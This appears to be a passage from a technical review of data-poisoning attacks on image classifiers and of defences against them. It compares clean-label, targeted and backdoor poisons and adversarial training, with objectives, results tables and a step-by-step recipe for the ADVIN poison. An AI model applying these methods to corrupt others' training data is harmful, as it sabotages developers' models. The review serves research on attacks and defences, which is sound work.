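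The fixed rule is the harder test. Every visible airplane in that training set is labeled "automobile", so a network could fit the data by learning to call airplanes automobiles, and it would then get almost every test image wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% therefore means the network learned a lot from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain non-robust features that are useful for classifying clean images.

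The result depends on the surrogate, the network used to compute the perturbations. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a robust surrogate trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A "shifted" answer is the label paired with the visible object in the relabelled data, such as "automobile" for a clean airplane.

| Surrogate | Random rule: correct | Fixed rule: correct | Fixed rule: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
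| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With the robust surrogate, the new network mostly learned to assign the wrong labels to the visible objects. A budget of 0.5 was usually too small to change the surrogate's prediction, so the perturbations contained little that predicted the adversarial class.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that made networks more robust without adversarial training. They started from random training images, changed each one until a robust network's internal features for it matched those for another image, and gave it that other image's label. A network trained normally on the new images reached 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Normal training on the original images gave only 4.5% at that budget. The training images alone can therefore determine much of what a network relies on.

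### Adversarial examples without useful features

Some adversarial examples teach a new network almost nothing about clean images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them by attacking one network f while keeping ten others f₁, …, f₁₀ correct. For an image with label y and adversarial class t, the attack minimises

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,x,y)$$

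The first term moves f toward the adversarial class. The second penalises any change that would also mislead the other networks. This penalty should exclude features that networks share. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with the fixed rule.

| Attack | Budget | Fools a new network | After training: correct | After training: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
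| Nakkiran's attack | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD | ℓ2 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack | ℓ2 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fooled the original network more than 98% of the time, but only ordinary PGD produced perturbations that other networks could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the perturbations from the other attack "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one network's weights.

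Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer. In their own tests, the original adversarial examples most often fooled the network designs that learned best from the relabelled data. Perturbations that fool only one network should therefore be poor training data.

Part of their reply is less convincing because it relies on a result that depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations. They argued that if PGD added only traces of useful features, their networks would have followed the visible objects and given more shifted answers than correct ones. Instead, 43.7% of answers were correct and 16.2% were shifted. But in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ run with ordinary PGD, shifted answers outnumbered correct ones. Nakkiran's ℓ2 budget was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues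 and gave a lower accuracy, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the budget, because Nakkiran also used a smaller network and 10 PGD steps instead of 100.

The dispute matters less for poisoning because an attacker can use ordinary PGD, which both sides agree produces features that carry over to other networks.

### Whole training sets under their original labels

Nakkiran pointed out that the relabelling experiment implies a clean-label poison. Class names don't affect training, so if a network trained on perturbed airplanes labelled "automobile" labels clean automobiles "automobile", a network trained on the same perturbed airplanes with their original label will label clean automobiles "airplane". From the 43.7% result, Nakkiran predicted that this poison would make a network give the neighbouring class's label 43.7% of the time. By the same argument, the network would be correct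 only 16.2% of the time, after changes of about 2 levels per value.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tested such poisons directly in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They perturbed every training image with 250 PGD steps on a standard surrogate and left the labels alone. Their untargeted version raised the loss for the correct class. Their class-targeted version instead minimised

$$\sum_i L\big(x_i+\delta_i,\;g(y_i),\;\theta^*\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

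where θ* are the surrogate's fixed weights and g assigns each class a different adversarial class. All images of one class therefore move toward the same other class. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images of an 18-layer ResNet trained on the poisoned data.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 66.6% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 40.1% | 45.1% |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 6.3% | 36.6% |
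| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 23.8% | 3.6% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.3% | 1.5% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the poisons at 8/255 made the network learn wrong answers rather than just removing information. Random noise at the same budget left accuracy at 90.5%.

Doubling the budget made a large difference to the untargeted poison on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the choice of adversarial class mattered far more than the budget. Fowl and colleagues suggest that an untargeted attack on ImageNet pushes images toward fairly few of its 1,000 classes. The features of those classes then appear under many labels, so they don't help tell the labels apart and the network ignores them. Untargeted poisons also varied in strength between runs, and the published figures come from one of the better runs.

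The strength of the attack also matters at a fixed budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 76.4% with the one-step attack FGSM, 16.5% with 50 PGD steps, 9.9% with 100 and 6.3% with 250. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adversarial examples made with 20 steps fail as poisons. A poison that fails at some budget may therefore work at the same budget if it is made with a stronger attack.

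The poison was weak when it was made with a robust surrogate. The ResNet trained on it kept 81.8% accuracy, and four other network designs kept between 77.7% and 85.6%. Fowl and colleagues do not give the surrogate's training budget. The result agrees with the relabelling experiment, where the visible object also remained the best predictor of the label after a small perturbation from a robust network. However, Turner and colleagues' backdoor poisons worked about equally well with robust and non-robust surrogates at their lowest ℓ2 budget.

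### How an unchanged picture can teach the wrong class

The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, shows how this is possible. Suppose an attacker shifts only the weak features of each training input by ε toward the other class and keeps the label. Someone who looks at the strong feature sees nothing wrong.

The weak features have a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label. The table gives the clean accuracy of the best possible classifier for the poisoned data. This classifier weights each feature according to how well that feature predicts the labels in the poisoned data.

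| Poison budget ε | Mean of weak features in training | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 99.7% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.04 | −0.01 | 6% |
| 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.6% |

At ε = 0.03, the weak features become useless and the classifier relies on the strong one. Slightly above that, the weak features become useful again with the opposite meaning. Clean inputs have the original weak features, which the classifier now treats as strong evidence for the wrong label. The budget has a threshold because the poison does little harm until it reverses a feature. Photographs have many features of different strengths, which probably reverse at different budgets. This would explain why accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls in stages.

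Fowl and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real networks. Their ResNet classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.2% of the same images without the perturbations. When dog images had perturbations toward "cat", the trained network misclassified clean cats as dogs. Clean accuracy rose from 6.3% to 79.0% when the untargeted poisons were given the labels the surrogate assigned to them, so the images did contain useful information about the classes, but under the wrong labels.

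In another test, they used relabelled class-targeted poisons and left out every photograph of a cat. The network could still recognise clean cats, which it had learned only from the perturbations on another class. However, it tended to classify clean frogs as trucks. The missing cat photographs were the ones with perturbations toward "frog", so the only frogs left in training were visible frogs labelled "truck". This suggests that a network uses visible objects when the perturbations provide no better signal.

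*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, another comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, objects that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without perturbations. Labels from a trained network contain information about how that network divides up images, and a new network may learn this information. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this amounts to passing on useful features, which is what they had proposed.

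Fowl and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much this could explain. They labelled photographs of house numbers with a CIFAR-10 network's predictions and trained a new ResNet on them. It reached 30.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above chance but far below the 79.0% reached by training on relabelled adversarial examples. Some of the learning may therefore come from the surrogate's labels, but more of it comes from the perturbed images.

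### The need to poison nearly everything

These poisons lose most of their effect if the victim has some clean images of every class. A network trained on only a clean 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images reached 82.3% accuracy, and adding the poisoned 90% raised this to 85.3%. When half the images were clean, accuracy was 92.5% without the poisoned half and 92.2% with it. The network can learn from the clean images which features really go with each label, so the poisoned images change its accuracy little.

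*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes this dependence on perturbing the whole dataset as the main weakness of existing methods. "Unlearnable examples" is a common name for availability poisons that people add to their own images before publishing them, so that nobody can train a useful model on them. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports a method that lowers accuracy only slightly when 10% to 30% of the training set is poisoned.

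Poisoning all the images of a few classes works much better. Fowl and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset of more than 10,000 people, at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on those 50 fell from 86% to 8%. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports accuracy near 0% on the protected classes and little change on the others. The effect depends on whether the victim has clean images of the protected class, which a larger budget does not change.

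### Poisons aimed at one test image

A targeted poison has to change the model's answer for only one image or a few, so it can work with far fewer poisoned images. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, attacked victims who adapt an existing network to a new task with a small dataset. To have a chosen frog photograph x_t classified as a ship, they perturbed five ship images p₁, …, p₅ so that the average of their features matched the features of the frog:

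$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_5}\;\sum_{i}\frac{\left\|\phi_i(x_t)-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j}\phi_i(p_j)\right\|_2^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|_2^2}$$

Here φ_i gives the features that surrogate i computes. If the victim trains only a final linear layer and that layer scores all five images higher for "ship" than for "frog", it does the same for a frog whose features equal the average of theirs. Using several surrogates makes it more likely that the frog's features also match this average in the victim's network.

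The table gives success rates for five poisoned images at different ℓ∞ budgets, apparently on the 0–1 scale.

| Budget | About how many levels out of 255 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 0.03 | 8 | 33.0% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 40.4% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 42.5% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 39.8% |
| 0.3 | 77 | 43.3% |

Success rises steeply up to a budget of about 0.05 and then barely changes. This is probably because a budget of 0.05 is enough to put the frog near the average in the surrogates, and the main remaining difficulty is that the victim's network computes different features, which larger pixel changes don't fix. The attacks stopped after 800 optimisation steps, though, so a longer search might make some use of the larger budgets. Adding poisoned images helped much more than raising the budget past 0.05. At a budget of 0.1, success rose from 28.0% with three poisoned images to 57.8% with ten.

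*MetaPoison* simulates two training steps on each of 24 partly trained networks and adjusts the poisoned images so that those steps move the chosen test image toward the wrong class. Its usual budget is 8 levels, plus a limited colour shift. In a test that targeted one bird image and poisoned 1% of the training set, larger limits gave higher success, but the paper reports notable poisoning even with a budget of 2 levels and half the usual colour shift. That test used only one target image, and success varied a lot between targets in the paper's other tests. The colour shift also lets a pixel change by more than the stated 2 levels.

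The same method raised the error rate by only a few percentage points when used against test images in general. Making the model misclassify all birds conflicts with every clean bird in the training data, whereas changing its decision for one bird conflicts with little of that data. An availability attacker avoids this conflict by perturbing all the data, but then needs a budget large enough to reverse the features that the network would otherwise rely on. A targeted attacker can't strengthen a trigger at test time, as a backdoor attacker can, but needs such a small change in the model that the budget soon stops being the limiting factor.

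### When the original label becomes wrong

At the budgets used by Fowl and colleagues, people can still see the original object in the poisoned images. If a much larger budget and a robust surrogate make a frog look like a deer to people, the label "frog" no longer matches the image. The poison is then ordinary label noise and not clean-label.

How much damage this does depends on how the wrong labels are distributed. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, and a share q of all images has been changed to look convincingly like another class. If the changes are spread evenly over the nine other classes, then among the pictures that look like deer, a share 1 − q has the label "deer" and each wrong label has a share q/9. "Deer" remains the most common label until q exceeds 90%. If instead all the changed frogs look like deer, and each other class likewise has its own target class, the pictures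 that look like deer have only two labels, and "frog" becomes the more common one once q exceeds 50%. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, people chose the adversarial class for 60% of targeted images at an ℓ2 budget of 30. At that rate, a class-targeted poison could make the wrong label the more common one.

An attacker who poisons a fraction of a percent of the data gets far less from this. A few mislabelled images hardly affect overall accuracy, and an inspector can find them. The extreme case of a targeted poison is a copy of the target frog labelled "ship". This teaches the wrong answer very directly, but it is not a clean-label attack. According to *MetaPoison*, the attack by Shafahi and colleagues relied on first blending a 30% copy of the target image into each poisoned image. This blending can change a pixel by up to 77 levels.

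An image's label can also look wrong to a person but still match features that a network can learn. In the toy problem, an attack with a budget of 2 on a robust surrogate reverses only the strong feature, so the weak ones still match the label. A standard network trained on the result could still learn the weak features and classify clean inputs well. It is unclear whether the faint patterns in a real image of a frog survive a perturbation that makes the frog look like a deer. The backdoor results of Turner and colleagues suggest that they don't survive well, because large perturbations made the victim model rely on the trigger.

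None of these experiments isolates the budget at which a clean-label poison becomes label noise. Fowl and colleagues tested no budget above 8/255. Aghakhani and colleagues used much larger budgets, but they perturbed five images at a time and used standard surrogates, which tend to produce perturbations that look like noise. Turner and colleagues covered the right range of budgets with a robust surrogate, but they measured how well a trigger worked.

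Recent work on unlearnable data doesn't fill the gap either. *When Priors Backfire* and *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* report how the results change with the share of images protected. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) varies a budget from 2/255 to 8/255, but it is the budget the victim uses for adversarial training. Many unlearnable examples also work differently, by adding an easy pattern for each label that the network learns instead of the objects. As with the checkerboard trigger, strengthening the pattern can make it more visible without making the picture look like another class.

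A suitable experiment would use a robust surrogate to perturb the whole CIFAR-10 training set at ℓ2 budgets from about 0.5 to 4.7, keep the original labels, and have people label a sample at each budget. Clean accuracy should start fairly high, as it did with the robust surrogate of Fowl and colleagues. If it fell only when people began to see other classes, visible mislabelling would be the cause. An earlier fall would suggest that features people can't see were responsible. If accuracy stayed high after the pictures had changed class, the original faint patterns would have remained.

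## How well do defences work against small and large perturbations?

A developer can remove poisoned images before training, or train in a way that limits the damage they do. If the attacker's budget allows large perturbations, a person is more likely to notice the poisoned images, but training methods are less able to limit the damage.

### Filtering and human inspection

Turner and colleagues tested a simple filter on the original backdoor attack, in which the poisoned images carry wrong labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on each of the 50,000 images in a training set, 100 of which were poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, including several that were clearly mislabelled. A random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one poisoned image on average.

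Deleting those 20 images would leave about 80, and the original attack needs only about 75. But a developer who finds several mislabelled images with the same square in the corner can search the rest of the dataset for that square, or reject the dataset.

Turner and colleagues did not run this filter on their clean-label poisons. It might flag many of them, because the attacker perturbs these images to raise a classifier's loss, and perturbations that transfer to the victim model would probably transfer to the filter's classifier too. An inspector then has to decide whether each flagged picture matches its label. If the budget is small, a picture labeled "airplane" still shows an airplane, and the inspector may conclude that the filter made a mistake, as a classifier trained on 1,024 images often does. A large budget may make the same picture look like a bird, which gives the inspector a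 reason to remove it.

The table extends this reasoning to other poisons. Turner and colleagues measured only the first case, and the other entries are predictions based on how attackers make the images.

| Poisoned image | Loss on a clean classifier | Does the picture match its label? |
|---|---|---|
| Frog with a trigger, relabelled "airplane" | High | No |
| Airplane with a small adversarial perturbation | Probably high | Yes |
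| Airplane with a large perturbation from a robust surrogate | High | Often not |
| Airplane perturbed to be easier to classify | Low | Yes |

A loss filter would rank the last kind among the least suspicious images in the dataset. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists filters that don't rely on the loss, but look for unusual nearest neighbours or cluster a network's internal features. Turner and colleagues noted that detection methods based on internal features or the trigger's structure have no formal guarantees, and that an attacker who knows about them may be able to avoid them.

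Filtering also fails if the attacker has poisoned every image, because nothing is left to train on. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, therefore looked for a way to learn from the poisoned images instead of discarding them.

### Adversarial training on poisoned images

Suppose an attacker moves a training image x by at most ε, which gives x̂, and leaves the label y alone. This ε is the poison budget. The clean image x is then within ε of x̂. Adversarial training with a training budget of ε searches the ball around x̂ for the highest loss, and x is in that ball, so

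$$L(x,y)\;\le\;\max_{\|x'-\hat{x}\|\le\varepsilon} L(x',y)$$

Averaged over all images, the loss on the clean data cannot exceed the adversarial loss on the poisoned data, so if adversarial training makes the adversarial loss small, the loss on the clean data is small too.

Tao and colleagues' argument works for any norm and any poison budget, as long as the training budget uses the same norm and is at least as large. With a smaller training budget, the clean image may lie outside the ball. The inequality does not guarantee that training will make the adversarial loss small, which becomes harder as the budget grows. Tao and colleagues also noted that the defence depends on the network generalising from training to test images.

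They tested it on six poisons that perturb the whole CIFAR-10 training set at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on clean test images.

| Poison | Standard training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Each image perturbed toward another class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each image perturbed toward its own class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
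| One adversarial pattern per class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| One helpful pattern per class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |
| Perturbations from a trained autoencoder | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |

Adversarial training brought accuracy back to about the level that adversarial training reaches on unpoisoned data. Random noise of the same size did little, so the network has to train on worst-case perturbations. This lowers clean accuracy by about nine points, even if nobody has poisoned the data.

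The training budget could also be smaller than the inequality requires. Against poisons with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.4 for the adversarial and helpful class patterns, 0.25 for perturbations computed for each image, and 0.1 for the random class patterns. These poisons are weaker than the worst case that the inequality covers.

Adversarial training also helped at a larger budget. On two ImageNet classes with a poison budget of 0.1, or about 26 levels, it gave 84% to 93% accuracy, compared with 48% to 84% for standard training. But guessing would give 50% on this task, and two classes of large photographs are much easier to separate than ten classes of tiny ones.

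A large training budget reduces accuracy less if the developer knows which part of the image is misleading and confines the perturbations to it. Tao and colleagues used a dataset in which each image joins an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Networks trained on it normally rely on the digit and ignore the photograph. When the digits were random at test time, a network trained adversarially on the whole image at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 had an accuracy of 51.6%, close to chance. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when Tao and colleagues let the training perturbations change the digit completely but not the photograph. A developer who suspects poisoning will rarely know so precisely which part of the image is misleading.

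### Poisons that make images easier to classify

The results above concern clean accuracy, but developers usually use adversarial training to make networks robust. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks trained on poisoned images still resist attacks at test time. The most harmful poison in their main comparison was the hypocritical perturbation, which lowers the loss for the correct label. It strengthens fragile patterns that already predict the label, so the network learns to rely on them.

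They explained this with a version of the toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. During adversarial training, the attack can shift every feature against the classifier by the training budget, so a weak feature is useful only if its mean is larger than that budget. The table uses the earlier example, in which the weak features have a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label, with a poison budget of 0.06.

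| Direction of the poison | Mean of weak features in training | Training budget | Mean left after the attack | Does the classifier use them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.03 | 0.06 | None | No |
| Toward the wrong class | −0.03 | 0.06 | None | No |
| Toward the correct class | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Toward the correct class | 0.09 | 0.09 | None | No |

In the third case, the remaining 0.03 equals the mean in the clean data. Adversarial training then produces the same classifier as standard training on clean data. This classifier is accurate on clean inputs but fails under attack. Tao and colleagues proved this for the best linear classifier. They also proved that the classifier keeps using the weak features until the training budget reaches the poison budget plus the original mean, which is 0.09 here.

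The same thing happened with real images, though less completely. The table gives results for networks adversarially trained at 8/255 on either unpoisoned images or images with hypocritical perturbations of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are datasets of small images with 100 and 200 classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, unpoisoned | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
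|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| SVHN | 94.0% | 96.1% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% | 55.9% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

Hypocritical perturbations raise clean accuracy, so a developer who checks only that will think the data is unusually good. The perturbations also lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 to 14 points on five other network designs. By contrast, the adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one point.

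An attacker has to guess how the victim will train. Under standard training, the hypocritical poison left clean accuracy at 75.9%, while Fowl and colleagues' poison lowered it to 8.6%. The hypocritical poison also weakened as the victim added clean images. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images clean, accuracy under PGD attack was 43.7%, compared with 37.6% when all were poisoned and 50.6% when none were.

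#### How large the training budget has to be

Protecting robust accuracy takes a larger training budget than protecting clean accuracy. The poisoned image x̂ lies within ε of the clean image x, and a test-time attack at the same budget adds another perturbation δ of size up to ε. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|(x+\delta)-\hat{x}\|\;\le\;\|\delta\|+\|x-\hat{x}\|\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

A ball of radius 2ε around x̂ therefore contains every image the attacker could present at test time. Tao and colleagues proved that minimising the adversarial loss at a training budget of 2ε ensures robustness at ε for any data and any poison within the budget. As with the earlier inequality, this helps only if training can make the loss small.

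In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the best training budgets were lower than that, between 12/255 and 14/255, which is 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison budget of 8/255. TRADES and MART in the table are variants of adversarial training.

| Training images | Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | PGD | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned | PGD | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
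| Poisoned | PGD | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |
| Poisoned | TRADES | 12/255 | 79.6% | 47.8% |
| Poisoned | MART | 14/255 | 77.3% | 47.7% |

Raising the training budget to 14/255 restored robustness but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Most of the lost accuracy had come from fragile features that the poison had strengthened. Clean accuracy was only about two points lower than with ordinary adversarial training on unpoisoned images. Data augmentation helped less. The best of four kinds, Gaussian smoothing, raised robust accuracy from 35.4% to 40.1%.

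The developer has an advantage because an attacker cannot change the poisoned images after publishing them, while the developer can retrain with a different perturbation budget. But the developer doesn't know the poison budget, and testing each budget takes a full run of adversarial training.

Adversarial training becomes impractical as a defence against poisoning at larger budgets. Guaranteed protection against a poison at 16/255 would require training at 32/255. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) trained a network at that budget on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, and it reached only 34.5% clean accuracy. Perturbations of that size also change the correct label of some images.

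### Poisons larger than the training budget

Wang and colleagues (not the group that compared gradients with edge maps) wanted a poison that would also lower the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Their method, ADVIN, used a poison budget of 32/255, four times the usual training budget.

1. Start with an untrained network, and assign each class the next class in the list as its adversarial class.
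2. Perturb every training image toward its adversarial class, using 60 PGD steps.
3. Adversarially train the network for 30 steps to give the perturbed images their adversarial class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network assigns the adversarial class to 99% of the perturbed images, then publish these images under their original labels.

The whole process usually takes less than one pass through the training data. A network trained on the result should associate each label with features of the next class. The table shows the results of training the victim at different budgets, with robust accuracy measured by 20 steps of PGD.

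| Training budget | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, ADVIN | Robust accuracy, unpoisoned | Robust accuracy, ADVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.6% | 18.1% | 29.3% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 90.2% | 22.2% | 41.1% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 56.5% | 51.7% | 0.6% |
| 16/255 | 67.9% | 67.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% |
| 32/255 | 34.5% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 27.8% |

With a training budget of 8/255, the network correctly classified over 95% of the poisoned training images even under attack, but it had almost no robustness on test images. With a budget of 16/255, the poison barely affected clean accuracy, even though this was only half the poison budget. However, the developer still gets 67.4% accuracy instead of the 85.1% that adversarial training at 8/255 would give on unpoisoned images. A large-budget poison can therefore do lasting damage by forcing the developer to use a large training budget.

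These images are probably not all clean-label poisons. Wang and colleagues judged from examples that a budget of 32/255 leaves the labels correct, but they made those examples with a fixed robust network rather than the full ADVIN procedure. They report no test with outside raters. The experiments described earlier changed the class of many CIFAR-10 images at this budget, so some ADVIN images may be mislabelled, and an inspector might find them.

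Including clean images works well against this poison too. When a fifth of the training set was clean, adversarial training at 8/255 reached 80.6% clean accuracy and 37.9% robust accuracy. Training on the clean fifth alone gave 74.0% and 35.2%, so adding the poisoned images helped slightly.

### Do these poisons need robust features?

Wang and colleagues argued that a poison must contain robust features to defeat adversarial training, because adversarial training discards non-robust ones. In an early version of their attack, poisons made with a standard network at 32/255 had almost no effect on an adversarially trained victim. Poisons made with a robust network lowered the victim's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%. The perturbations also had to move all images of a class toward the same adversarial class; choosing that class at random for each image did not work.

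Another of their experiments fits this claim less well. They ran the ADVIN procedure with standard training instead of adversarial training in step 3. The resulting poison did less damage than ADVIN, but it still lowered clean accuracy by about 16 points and robust accuracy by about 46 points, which removed nearly all of the victim's robustness.

Tao and colleagues disputed the claim in 2022, because their perturbations do harm by strengthening non-robust features and need no more than the training budget. Their surrogate was only slightly robust, trained with a budget of 2/255. Fowl and colleagues' poisons were weak when made with a robust surrogate, and Tao and colleagues suggested this was because the poisons moved images away from the correct class, which adversarial training tolerates well.

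Much of the disagreement arises because the two attacks have different aims. Hypocritical perturbations lower robust accuracy but leave clean accuracy high, while ADVIN lowers both. If a poison stays within the training budget, a network with a low adversarial loss on the poisoned images must also have a low loss on the clean ones. An attacker who wants the victim to fit the poisoned data well but fail on clean images therefore has to exceed that budget, with patterns that survive the victim's own perturbations. Wang and colleagues' claim is plausible for attacks with this aim, but Tao and colleagues' results contradict it for attacks on robust accuracy alone.

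Whether a feature is robust also depends on the dataset. In the toy problem, a weak feature has a mean of 0.09 in the poisoned data, which exceeds the training budget of 0.06, so it is robust there. Its mean in the clean data is only 0.03, so the victim learns a feature that is not robust on clean data.

### Poisons aimed at one test image

The inequality that supports adversarial training concerns the average loss over all images, so it doesn't rule out a network that is accurate overall but misclassifies the one image a targeted attacker has chosen. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of attack on networks adversarially trained at 2/255, using poison budgets from 4/255 to 16/255.

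Their method builds on an earlier attack called Witches' Brew. For a test image x_t that should receive the wrong label t, the attacker perturbs training images so that learning from them changes the network's weights in the same direction as learning to label x_t as t:

$$\max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(\hat{x},y,\theta),\;\nabla_\theta L(x_t,t,\theta)\Big)$$

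Witches' Brew computes these gradients on a standard surrogate. Zhang and colleagues used a robust surrogate, trained at the budget they expected the victim to use. They also raised the loss on the poisoned images, so that the perturbations added during adversarial training would change those images less.

The table gives success rates at a poison budget of 16/255. The attacker poisoned 4% of the training images for CIFAR-10 and 0.5% for Tiny ImageNet. The surrogate was always an 18-layer ResNet.

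| Dataset | Victim | Witches' Brew | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, standard training | 95.0% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, adversarial training | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet, adversarial training | 32.5% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG, adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training stopped the Witches' Brew poisoning attack on CIFAR-10, but not an attack designed to beat adversarial training. The network poisoned by this second attack had almost the same overall accuracy as a clean one, so testing it on held-out images would not reveal the attack. The attack failed on a network with a different architecture from the attacker's unless the attacker could also perturb the test image by up to 2/255. With that perturbation, it succeeded 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 80% on Tiny ImageNet.

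The attack's success depended heavily on the poison budget. A budget of 8/255 was enough on Tiny ImageNet but did not always work on CIFAR-10. Even that is four times the training budget, which Zhang and colleagues kept at 2/255 in their main tests of this attack. They expected that a poison would have to exceed the training budget to change the label of an unperturbed test image. If so, training at 8/255 would defeat many of these poisons, but the experiments do not show this.

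Stopping training earlier may also help. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on one poisoned dataset for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the data. The attack never succeeded after 40 epochs, succeeded 62.5% of the time after 60, and always succeeded after 80. In the longer runs, robust accuracy on test images started to fall before training ended, which is known as robust overfitting. A developer can detect this fall with held-out images and stop training. However, this experiment used only one target image, and in the main experiments, where the attacker poisoned four times as many images, the attack often succeeded after 40 epochs.

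### Triggers and patches

An ℓ∞ training budget offers little protection against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot. Turner and colleagues' trigger can change a pixel value by up to 255 levels, far more than any practical training budget allows. Tao and colleagues cite a finding that backdoor attacks stop working once the training budget exceeds the size of the trigger. Adversarial training might therefore help against a faint checkerboard of 10/255, but not against a black-and-white square. Tao and colleagues' 2021 paper also cites experiments in which adversarial training made backdoor attacks stronger. One possible reason is that the training removes many of the fragile features that compete with the trigger but does not remove a strong trigger.

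Adversarial training for poisoning can use something other than the usual ε-ball. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts the training procedure to data poisoning itself and reports success against a variety of attacks. With this approach, the developer has to anticipate the type of poison as well as its size.

Patches can also reduce overall accuracy. When Wang and colleagues restricted ADVIN to a 16×16 square, a quarter of each CIFAR-10 image, clean accuracy after adversarial training at 8/255 fell to 44.2%, compared with 56.5% when they perturbed the whole image. With an 8×8 square, it fell only to 72.2%.

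Zhang and colleagues designed stickers for people who want to stop others from training on their published images. The stickers cover only a small part of the picture, but their pixels can take any value. An inspector will easily see the stickers but will find every label correct. Zhang and colleagues intended the stickers to be visible, to warn anyone collecting the images without permission.
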